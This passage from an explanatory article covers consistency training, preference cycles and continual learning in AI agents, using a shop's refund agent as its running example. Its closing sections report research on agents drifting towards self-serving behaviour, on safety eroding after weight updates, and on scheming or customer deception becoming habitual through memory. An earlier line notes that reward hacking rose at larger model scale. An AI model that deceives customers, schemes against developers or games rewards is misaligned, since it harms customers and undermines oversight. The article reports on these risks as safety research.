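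Researchers often track this narrowing with entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose the shop's agent handles the kettle case in four equally likely ways. It checks the order record and refunds €64, checks the courier's record and refunds €64, refunds €46 by mistake, or refuses. The entropy is 2 bits and half the runs are correct. If training leaves only the two correct routes, equally likely, the entropy falls to 1 bit and every run is correct. If it leaves one correct route and the refusal, equally likely, the entropy is also 1 bit, but half the runs still fail. An agent that always refuses has zero entropy and gets every run wrong.

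*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) makes the same point about mathematical reasoning. A fall in entropy can mean that the model makes fewer errors, that it has stopped phrasing the same solution in different ways, or that it has lost valid strategies. The paper therefore proposes grouping successful solutions by strategy and counting the loss of a strategy as harmful only if the model also solves fewer problems over many attempts or does worse on unfamiliar ones.

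Such losses seem to occur. According to *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that this kind of training can make a model succeed more often on single attempts but do worse than the base model when both get many attempts. This can happen if, for example, the base model solves each of two problems with probability 0.3, while the trained model solves one with probability 0.95 and never solves the other.

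| | Average success, one attempt | Average success, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 99.7% |
| After training | 47.5% | 50% |

The trained model is better if the shop runs its agent once per customer, but worse if an engineer can run sixteen attempts and has a reliable test for picking the one that works. It is also consistently wrong on the second problem, so engineers can no longer use disagreement between runs as a sign that the problem is hard. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models whose entropy had collapsed further were worse calibrated, meaning their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right.

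### Preferences that go round in a circle

An agent can answer every paraphrase of a question the same way and still make inconsistent choices. Economists usually require preferences to be complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever the agent finds A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, it also finds A at least as good as C. If the list of options is finite, these conditions guarantee that the options can be ranked, possibly with ties. Each option can then be assigned a number, called its utility, so that the agent prefers options with higher utility and is indifferent between options with equal utility.

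A cycle of preferences breaks transitivity and can cost money. Suppose the shop has a second agent that buys stock. It prefers supplier A's kettles to B's, B's to C's, and C's to A's. It holds a contract with A, and a trader offers to swap that for a contract with C for a fee of €1. The agent accepts. It pays another euro to move from C to B, and a third to move from B back to A. It now has the contract it started with and €3 less, and after a hundred such rounds it has lost €300.

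This "money pump" works only if each preference is strong enough to be worth €1 and all three stay the same as the agent loses money. The trader must be able to offer every swap, and the agent must judge each one without considering past or future trades. An agent that remembers its past trades can refuse to buy back a contract it has already paid to give up. If the harness keeps no record of them, each model call includes only the current swap, which looks attractive. A ledger and a spending limit would stop the losses without removing the cycle.

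Incomplete preferences create a subtler risk, which is that an agent makes a series of swaps that leaves it worse off. Suppose an agent has no preference between €64 and a replacement kettle, or between the kettle and €60, although it clearly prefers €64 to €60. It might swap €64 for the kettle and then the kettle for €60, losing €4. Lacking a preference differs from being indifferent, because an indifferent agent would value the kettle at one exact amount and notice the loss. Memory helps here too, because the agent can refuse anything worse than an option it has already given up.

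### Whether models have a single utility function

*Utility Engineering* (2025) reported that models' choices across many scenarios fit a single utility function increasingly well as models became more capable. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. It asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, fitted a utility to each outcome, and used the utilities to predict choices left out of the fitting. The predictions were 94.4% accurate on average and at least 88.9% accurate for every combination of model and subject.

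A ranking of outcomes can predict a model's choices with high accuracy even if some of those choices form cycles. Twenty outcomes make 190 pairs, so a ranking that gets five pairs wrong still predicts 97% of the choices correctly. The choices may also depend on something other than the outcomes, such as the order of the options. Suppose a model picks a refund over store credit 70% of the time when the refund is listed first and 40% when it is listed second. The average is 55%, which looks like a mild preference for refunds, but on the log-odds scale that softmax uses, an option's position has nearly three times as much influence as its content.

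*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) explains why a model's utility function can look more real than it is. When a model must answer with one token, softmax picks it using the same formula economists use to describe choices based on utility. Any single menu therefore yields a set of "utilities", even if the model favours the letter A. They are real utilities only if they stay the same when the options are reordered or another option is added. The study found that models sensitive to the order of the options also tended to be sensitive to which options were on the menu. Within those limits, it could still estimate recognisable attitudes to risk.

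*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) questions the assumption that inconsistent choices are noise around one ranking. Suppose a model follows one of three rankings at random, each a third of the time: A > B > C, B > C > A, or C > A > B. It then picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times out of three. Every ranking is coherent, but the overall choices form a cycle. In the standard model of noise around a single ranking, the higher-ranked option always wins more than half the time, so this cycle can't occur. Across seven models and four tasks, a mixture of rankings often explained the inconsistencies better than a single one. This resembles the mixture of personas described earlier, and in both cases a good fit doesn't prove that the separate rankings or characters exist.

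The format of the question can also hide a lack of preference. The prompts in *Incoherent Values?* (2026) required a final answer of A or B, whether or not the model reasoned first. A model that can't compare two outcomes has to name one anyway, so its preferences look complete. A tester could add "no preference" as an option and, if the model picks it, improve one outcome slightly. An indifferent model should then choose the improved outcome, so a model that still reports no preference may be unable to compare the two.

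Even coherent answers may not guide a model's behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* confirmed its models' rankings, then used those rankings in experiments on behaviour and found what its subtitle calls a "utility-behavior gap". The shop could look for such a gap by comparing the remedy its agent says it prefers with the remedies it gives to a hundred customers. Some of Menon and colleagues' trading agents showed a similar gap, identifying the right investment goal but keeping the wrong stocks.

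Consistency training could in principle remove a cycle by presenting all three pairs together and penalising answers that form a cycle. Pres and colleagues' objective allows for groups of any size. But reversing any one of the three choices breaks the cycle, and the penalty doesn't indicate which choice is the mistake. Training could therefore leave the purchasing agent always preferring the supplier whose kettles arrive cracked, which would protect it from money pumps but leave the shop paying for many refunds.

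### Telling consistency from rigidity

A fair test uses wordings that the training did not include. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) used a single prompt format to train models to produce random samples from a stated distribution. To test them, it reworded the prompt, put it into a structured format and added an irrelevant sentence about the weather. For all 12 models, the trained version did better on its worst wording than the original did on its best. Sadrieh and Štefánik's results show why the test also needs new tasks. The shop, for example, might train on refund requests and test on changes of address.

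The agent should still respond to differences that matter. *MetaAct* (2026) shows a good way to check this, using a set of rules that block an agent's unhelpful actions. The researchers replayed 715 actions with the agent's goal rewritten. Four versions that kept the goal's meaning left every decision unchanged, while one that changed the meaning caused 22 additional blocks. Some of the rules never read the goal, so they would have given the same decisions for any wording of it. Only the change of meaning showed that the other rules were using the goal.

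The shop could write two kinds of pairs. In the first kind, both messages should get the same action, as with "refund the €64" and "could I have my €64 back?" In the second kind, they should get different actions, as with "refund the €64" and "don't refund the €64 yet." An agent that always refunds gets every pair of the first kind right and every pair of the second kind wrong. An agent that tosses a coin for each message to decide whether to pay or wait gets about half of each kind right.

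An agent can pass both tests and still be wrong in every run, like the one that counts the thirty-day return period from the date of the order. Someone has to check its answers against the returns policy before consistency training, so that the training doesn't copy the error, and again afterwards. Africa and Mani recommend testing again after training and at the model size the developer will use. In their exploratory runs with 70-billion-parameter models, methods that had reduced reward hacking in smaller models increased it.

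## Updating the weights after deployment

Consistency training normally ends before an agent starts work. After six months of refund cases, the shop's agent may have noted that one courier marks parcels as delivered a day early. It is harder to write down a skill, such as judging from a customer's first two sentences whether her kettle broke in the post or at home. People learn such skills through practice and use them without looking anything up. Continual learning could let an agent do the same by changing its weights.

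The harness doesn't have to retrieve a skill that is stored in the weights, so it can't fail to do so. Training can also change dispositions, such as how readily the agent asks for a photograph before paying. But an engineer can't read and correct a trained habit the way they can correct one line of a note, because the habit is stored across billions of weights.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, covers both kinds of learning with one formula:

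(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the weights, s is whatever the harness stores, e is the new experience and U is the update rule. An agent that only keeps notes changes s but not θ.

### The update loop

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, ran 127 simulated "lives" of small agents that trained at night on their own work. Most worked in WebShop, a simulated online shop, with a model of 0.6 billion parameters. The loop has five steps:

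1. Collect experience. The agent attempts 30 tasks a day, and a simulated user reacts to each attempt in words.
2. Select lessons. A judge decides which attempts are good enough to learn from.
3. Train. Overnight, the software trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen original model. It mixes in recent lessons from earlier days.
4. Test for losses. In the morning, the agent takes a fixed exam on 50 tasks that it never trains on.
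5. Deploy the new adapter or roll back to the old one. Kongsilp always deployed it, to see what would happen.

The second step mattered most. When the judge had the true outcome of each attempt, the exam score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week. In the one such life that ran for a year, the score then stayed between 55 and 64. When the model judged its own attempts, the average score reached 55 by day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14. Showing it what the user had said didn't help. Five lives of that kind peaked at an average of 52 and ended the year at 5. In shorter runs, changing the design of the adapter didn't prevent the decline.

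Training mostly made the agents more likely to buy something. Before training, they bought something in 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps while still browsing. After training with the accurate judge, they bought something in 99%, but the purchases matched the requests no better than before.

Users' reactions don't reliably show whether an agent completed its task. On a customer-service benchmark where the customer couldn't see the outcome, 80% of the lessons came from failed tasks for which the customer had thanked the agent. A customer might, for example, thank a shop's agent for a refund that never arrives.

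Continual fine-tuning also lacks reliable ways to undo errors, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) counts among the method's main drawbacks. The shop can save each night's adapter, but if it discovers on Friday that Monday's training included a bad lesson, going back to Sunday's adapter also discards four days of good ones. To keep those, it has to retrain from Sunday's adapter without the bad lesson. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) notes that developers usually check an update only after making it, if they check at all. It tests an alternative for harness changes, in which the search itself rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already do.

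### How new training erases old skills

A network that trains on new data can lose abilities it had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model with a single weight w is enough to show how. Suppose its error on task A is (w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1, and its error on task B is (w + 1)², which is lowest at w = −1. After training on A, w is 1. Training on B alone then repeatedly moves w a little way down the slope of B's error:

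w ← w − 0.1 × 2(w + 1)

The first step takes w from 1 to 0.6, the second takes it to 0.28, and after ten steps it is −0.79. Eventually w settles at −1, where the error on A has risen from 0 to 4. Nothing opposes this change because B's training data contain nothing about A.

Replay mixes old examples into the new training. With equal numbers from both tasks, w settles at 0, where the error on each is 1. Penalizing changes to the weights has a similar effect and doesn't require old examples. Adding 3(w − 1)² to B's error makes w settle at 0.5, where the error is 0.25 on A and 2.25 on B. Elastic weight consolidation, one such method, penalizes changes more heavily for weights that mattered more to earlier tasks. With only one weight, these methods can divide the error between the tasks but can't eliminate it.

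A larger model can sometimes keep both tasks, but only if the training method uses the extra capacity. Suppose a second weight v is active only on task B, so the output is w on A and w + v on B. The values w = 1 and v = −2 then fit both tasks perfectly. Training on B alone doesn't find them, because both weights affect B's error equally and so move by the same amount, from (1, 0) to (0, −1). This solves B but leaves an error of 1 on A. Either replay or freezing w while training on B would lead to the perfect solution.

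Papers disagree on whether larger language models forget less in practice. *CLaaS* (2026) states that forgetting gets worse as models grow, while *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) states that scale makes models more robust to forgetting. Both appear to cite the same study for their claims.

### Training only a few weights

Sparse memory fine-tuning resembles the solution that freezes w. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced part of one layer in a model of 1.3 billion parameters with a table of a million memory slots. Each token uses only a few of these slots. To find the ones that are specific to a new fact, the researchers scored each slot i:

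score(i) = share of lookups in this batch × ln[(N + 1) / (nᵢ + 1)]

Here N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text (1,000 in the main experiments), and nᵢ is the number of those batches that use the slot. A slot that gets 2% of the lookups but is also used in 999 of the ordinary batches scores 0.00002, while a slot that gets 1% of the lookups and is used in nine ordinary batches scores 0.046. The method trains the highest-scoring slots (500 in the main test on facts) and freezes everything else.

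The model then learned 1,000 trivia facts in sequence. With the sparse method, its score on a separate set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% with LoRA and 89% with training all the weights. It also learned the new facts at least as well with the sparse method. Part of the advantage came from a different optimizer, but the model still forgot less with the sparse method when all three methods used the same one.

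Most existing models have no such memory table. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, added one to an already trained model with 0.5 billion parameters. This damaged the model at first, so they had to retrain the new parts on general instructions before teaching it anything new. The sparse method again caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning. Their own formula for choosing slots helped on one set of questions but caused slightly more forgetting on another.

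### Letting the model write its own lessons

A model can also prepare its own training data. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model writes out the implications of a passage and trains on them. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for writing implications that later help it answer questions about the passage without the passage in its input.

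A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 32.7% of such questions correctly before training. Training on the passage alone raised the score only to 33.5%. Adding implications that the model itself had drawn from the passage raised it to 39.7%. After the reinforcement learning, it reached 47.0%, slightly more than with implications written by the much larger GPT-4.1.

However, SEAL's scores on earlier passages gradually fell as it learned from new ones, though they didn't collapse. SEAL also needs a lot of compute, because testing one set of implications means training and testing a whole model, which takes 30–45 seconds. A round of reinforcement learning tests 250 sets, which would take two to three hours one at a time.

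### Staying close to what the model already does

On-policy training uses the model's own current outputs, while off-policy training uses outputs from another source, such as an expert's answers. Suppose the shop's agent handles a certain refund by card in 60% of runs and by bank transfer in 30%, and gets it wrong in 10%. Either payment method is acceptable. Reinforcement learning that rewards both can remove the mistakes and keep the two-to-one ratio, giving 67% card payments and 33% transfers. Training on an expert's examples that all happen to use transfers pushes the agent towards using transfers every time.

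Both agents now get every refund right, but the second has changed far more. The KL divergence from the original behaviour is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 for the first agent and −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.20 for the second. *RL's Razor* proves that, under certain conditions, on-policy reinforcement learning finds the solution with the smallest KL divergence from the original model, out of all those that do the task perfectly.

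The study also tested whether staying close to the original model reduces forgetting. When 3-billion-parameter models learned mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use through reinforcement learning, their scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. Models that made the same progress through supervised fine-tuning on fixed answers lost much of their earlier ability. In a small image-recognition experiment, KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the weight change accounted for 34–58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%. Supervised training on answers chosen to keep the model close to the original caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so distance from the original model seems to matter more than the training algorithm.

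On-policy data need not be regenerated after every weight update. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that generating new examples at the start of each pass through the data could be enough to reduce forgetting, while examples generated only once, before training, led to severe forgetting.

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which the shop may not have. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses expert examples instead. One copy of the model, the teacher, has an example in its prompt, and another copy, the student, doesn't. The student answers, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's, so that it learns to answer as if it had the example. On one tool-use test, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 42% of problems without an example and 100% with one, so the student had a lot to learn from the teacher. One model trained this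 way learned science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn without losing the earlier skills, whereas a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning lost each skill once it started on the next.

### A comparison on equal terms

These experiments used different models and tasks, so their scores can't be compared directly. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on the same task. They taught a 4-billion-parameter model twenty invented facts, one at a time. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled. They then asked the model new questions about the first nineteen facts.

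| Training method | Correct answers about earlier facts |
|---|---|
| Supervised, same statement repeated | 1% |
| Distillation, off-policy | 13% |
| Distillation, on-policy (two versions) | 27% and 31% |
| Supervised, 24 varied examples per fact | 46% |

On-policy training forgot less than off-policy training here too, but plain supervised training on varied examples did better than either. How the model learned later facts mattered more than how it learned the fact being tested. After learning ten later facts from repeated statements, the model answered 8–9% of questions about the earlier fact correctly, compared with 44–48% after learning them from varied examples. O'Neill and colleagues point out that repetition also changed the weights more, which may explain part of the gap.

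The model sometimes retained traces of facts it could no longer recall. After training with repeated statements, it couldn't answer any question about some of the facts, but it still assigned the original statements a much higher probability than it had before learning them. Over two thirds of its wrong answers about those facts contained material from a fact it learned later. For example, it might answer a question about Zorvathine with the last fact it had learned.

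Even the best method made the model worse at other tasks. After the model was trained on varied examples of twenty facts, its average score on a small set of general tests fell from 81.0% to 62.3%, and its score for using facts supplied in its prompt fell from 83.3% to 73.9%. An agent that updates its weights this way could therefore become worse at using its notes.

### Test-time training and nested learning

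Test-time training changes a model's weights while it reads. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes a model that keeps learning to predict the next token of its input, which compresses the input into its weights. At 3 billion parameters, its accuracy improved with longer inputs just as an ordinary model's did, and it was 2.7 times faster than the ordinary model at 128,000 tokens. The method mainly helps with long inputs. It contributes to continual learning only if useful changes survive into later interactions, as *Continual Learning Exam* points out. If the harness restores the original weights after each conversation, the agent still forgets promises it made in earlier ones.

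*Nested Learning* (2025) is more theoretical. It treats a neural network as a system of nested optimization problems, and parts of the network as associative memories, which learn to connect one thing with another. On this view, a model's design and its training are less distinct than they seem, and designers can look for new kinds of memory between the two.

### Whether deployed agents learn in their weights

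Research from the second half of 2026 still treats frozen weights as normal for deployed agents. *Learning on the Job* (2026) says that developers rarely, if ever, update the weights of deployed agents. *Continual Learning Exam* tested 17 combinations of harness and model, all with frozen weights, and describes Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex as learning through memories and stored skills. Both papers are by outside researchers, who can't rule out an unannounced trial, but neither gives any sign that a leading agent changes its weights between episodes.

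Two other changes are easy to mistake for this one. A company may release a retrained model, which makes the shop's agent behave differently, but every customer gets the same version and the company can test it before release. An agent may also improve because the harness has saved better notes. *Learning on the Job* tested this by turning feedback into short written insights. On the stronger of its two models, corrections raised the success rate on single attempts from 0.248 to 0.397 with no change to the weights.

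The benchmark's low scores show that the work is hard, but they are weak evidence that notes are not enough, because they give little indication of how much the agents learned between levels. Each of the 120 tasks has five levels, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks. An agent that learned nothing and had a 0.75 probability of passing each level it reached would do about as well, passing about 46% of all levels and completing about 24% of tasks.

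### Copies that grow apart

If agents start to learn by updating their weights, two copies can become inconsistent with each other even when they share all their notes. In one of Kongsilp's experiments, five agents started from the same model and used the same training method, but they met different tasks and users. A separate small model judged each attempt from the user's reaction. After 14 days, two agents scored 55 and 57, and the other three scored between 0 and 3.

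The three agents had gone wrong on the first night. In one case, a user had asked for loafers in size 6.5 and the agent had bought nothing. The user politely thanked it for trying and left, and the judge gave the attempt full marks. Each agent trained on one to three attempts like this and stopped buying things. That left them with few successes to learn from, and failures made up at least 96% of their lessons over the two weeks.

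Kongsilp then built a stricter judge that first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict. One of the five agents still collapsed after a single bad lesson. The other four scored 53–60 on day 14 but only 9–22 on day 60. Their lessons stayed accurate but were too few to maintain the skill.

The morning exam would have revealed the sudden collapses, because the score fell from about 13 to almost nothing overnight. The slow decline is harder to detect because a fall from 57 to 15 over 46 days averages less than one point a day, which is too small to distinguish from chance on a test of 50 tasks. The shop should therefore compare each new version with the best earlier one as well as with yesterday's.

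Copies whose weights have diverged are also hard to merge. The shop can merge two sets of notes and remove the contradictions, but if one copy has learned w = 1 and the other w = −1, averaging their weights gives 0, which suits neither task.

A weight update can also make a single agent inconsistent over time. Suppose an agent promises a refund on Tuesday and the shop updates the agent's weights on Wednesday night. On Friday, the updated model reads the promise and may treat it as less binding than the old model did. To reproduce Tuesday's decision, an engineer now needs the old weights as well as the saved input and seed.

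### Values and safety tests

Updates can change an agent's values as well as its skills, even without the harmful examples that cause emergent misalignment. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites findings that training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety behaviour. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested models before and after they trained on data they had generated themselves. All of them became less safe, and the study describes the loss as cumulative. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that agents can shift towards self-serving behaviour as they learn from what is rewarded or from what other agents do. Freezing the weights doesn't fully prevent such changes. *SEABench* (2026) examines agents whose saved skills and settings lead to misaligned behaviour in later, unrelated tasks.

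Organisations have to repeat safety tests after every such update, which many can't afford, according to *Learning on the Job*. If a thousand shops each update their agent every night, they produce 365,000 versions a year, and even a very good test would miss some harmful ones. If each update has a 0.1% chance of introducing a harmful change that the test misses, a shop has about a 31% chance of deploying at least one within a year.

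The shop can limit the damage by putting its most important rules where training can't change them, like the €50 limit built into the refund tool. No such safeguard exists for most of what people mean by values, such as being honest with a customer who hasn't noticed that she is owed money.

### Herd's argument that memory changes alignment

Seth Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that this problem will become central. He uses "memory" for any learning during deployment that lasts beyond one session, including both notes and weight updates. He reasons that a person who can't form new memories is hard to employ for office work, so agents that learn on the job will have a large advantage and companies will build them. As these agents accumulate new beliefs and habits, their effective alignment, meaning the goals and values they act on, may change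 after their developers have finished testing them.

In the first reply to the post, Noosphere89 supports the premise, arguing that a lack of memory is probably the only obstacle to AI systems that could replace remote workers. Anyone who expects very capable AI should therefore, in Noosphere89's view, expect it to have memory.

Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* adds a more specific danger to Herd's argument. An AI system that at first schemes against its developers only occasionally might come to do so consistently through updates to its long-term memory. In statistical terms, learning would turn variance into bias. Suppose an agent misleads customers in one run out of a hundred. Without memory, the next run starts afresh. But if the agent saves the deception as a method that worked, or trains on it as a success, later runs may repeat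 it. Redwood Research thinks some of the plausible countermeasures would require relatively few resources.

Herd's economic premise is strong, since companies already sell agents with written memory, but how far alignment would drift is less clear. In Kongsilp's year-long run with an accurate judge, performance stayed steady through hundreds of updates, so learning doesn't inevitably degrade an agent. But that judge had access to the true outcome of every purchase, and nobody has a comparable way to measure whether an agent still has its intended values.
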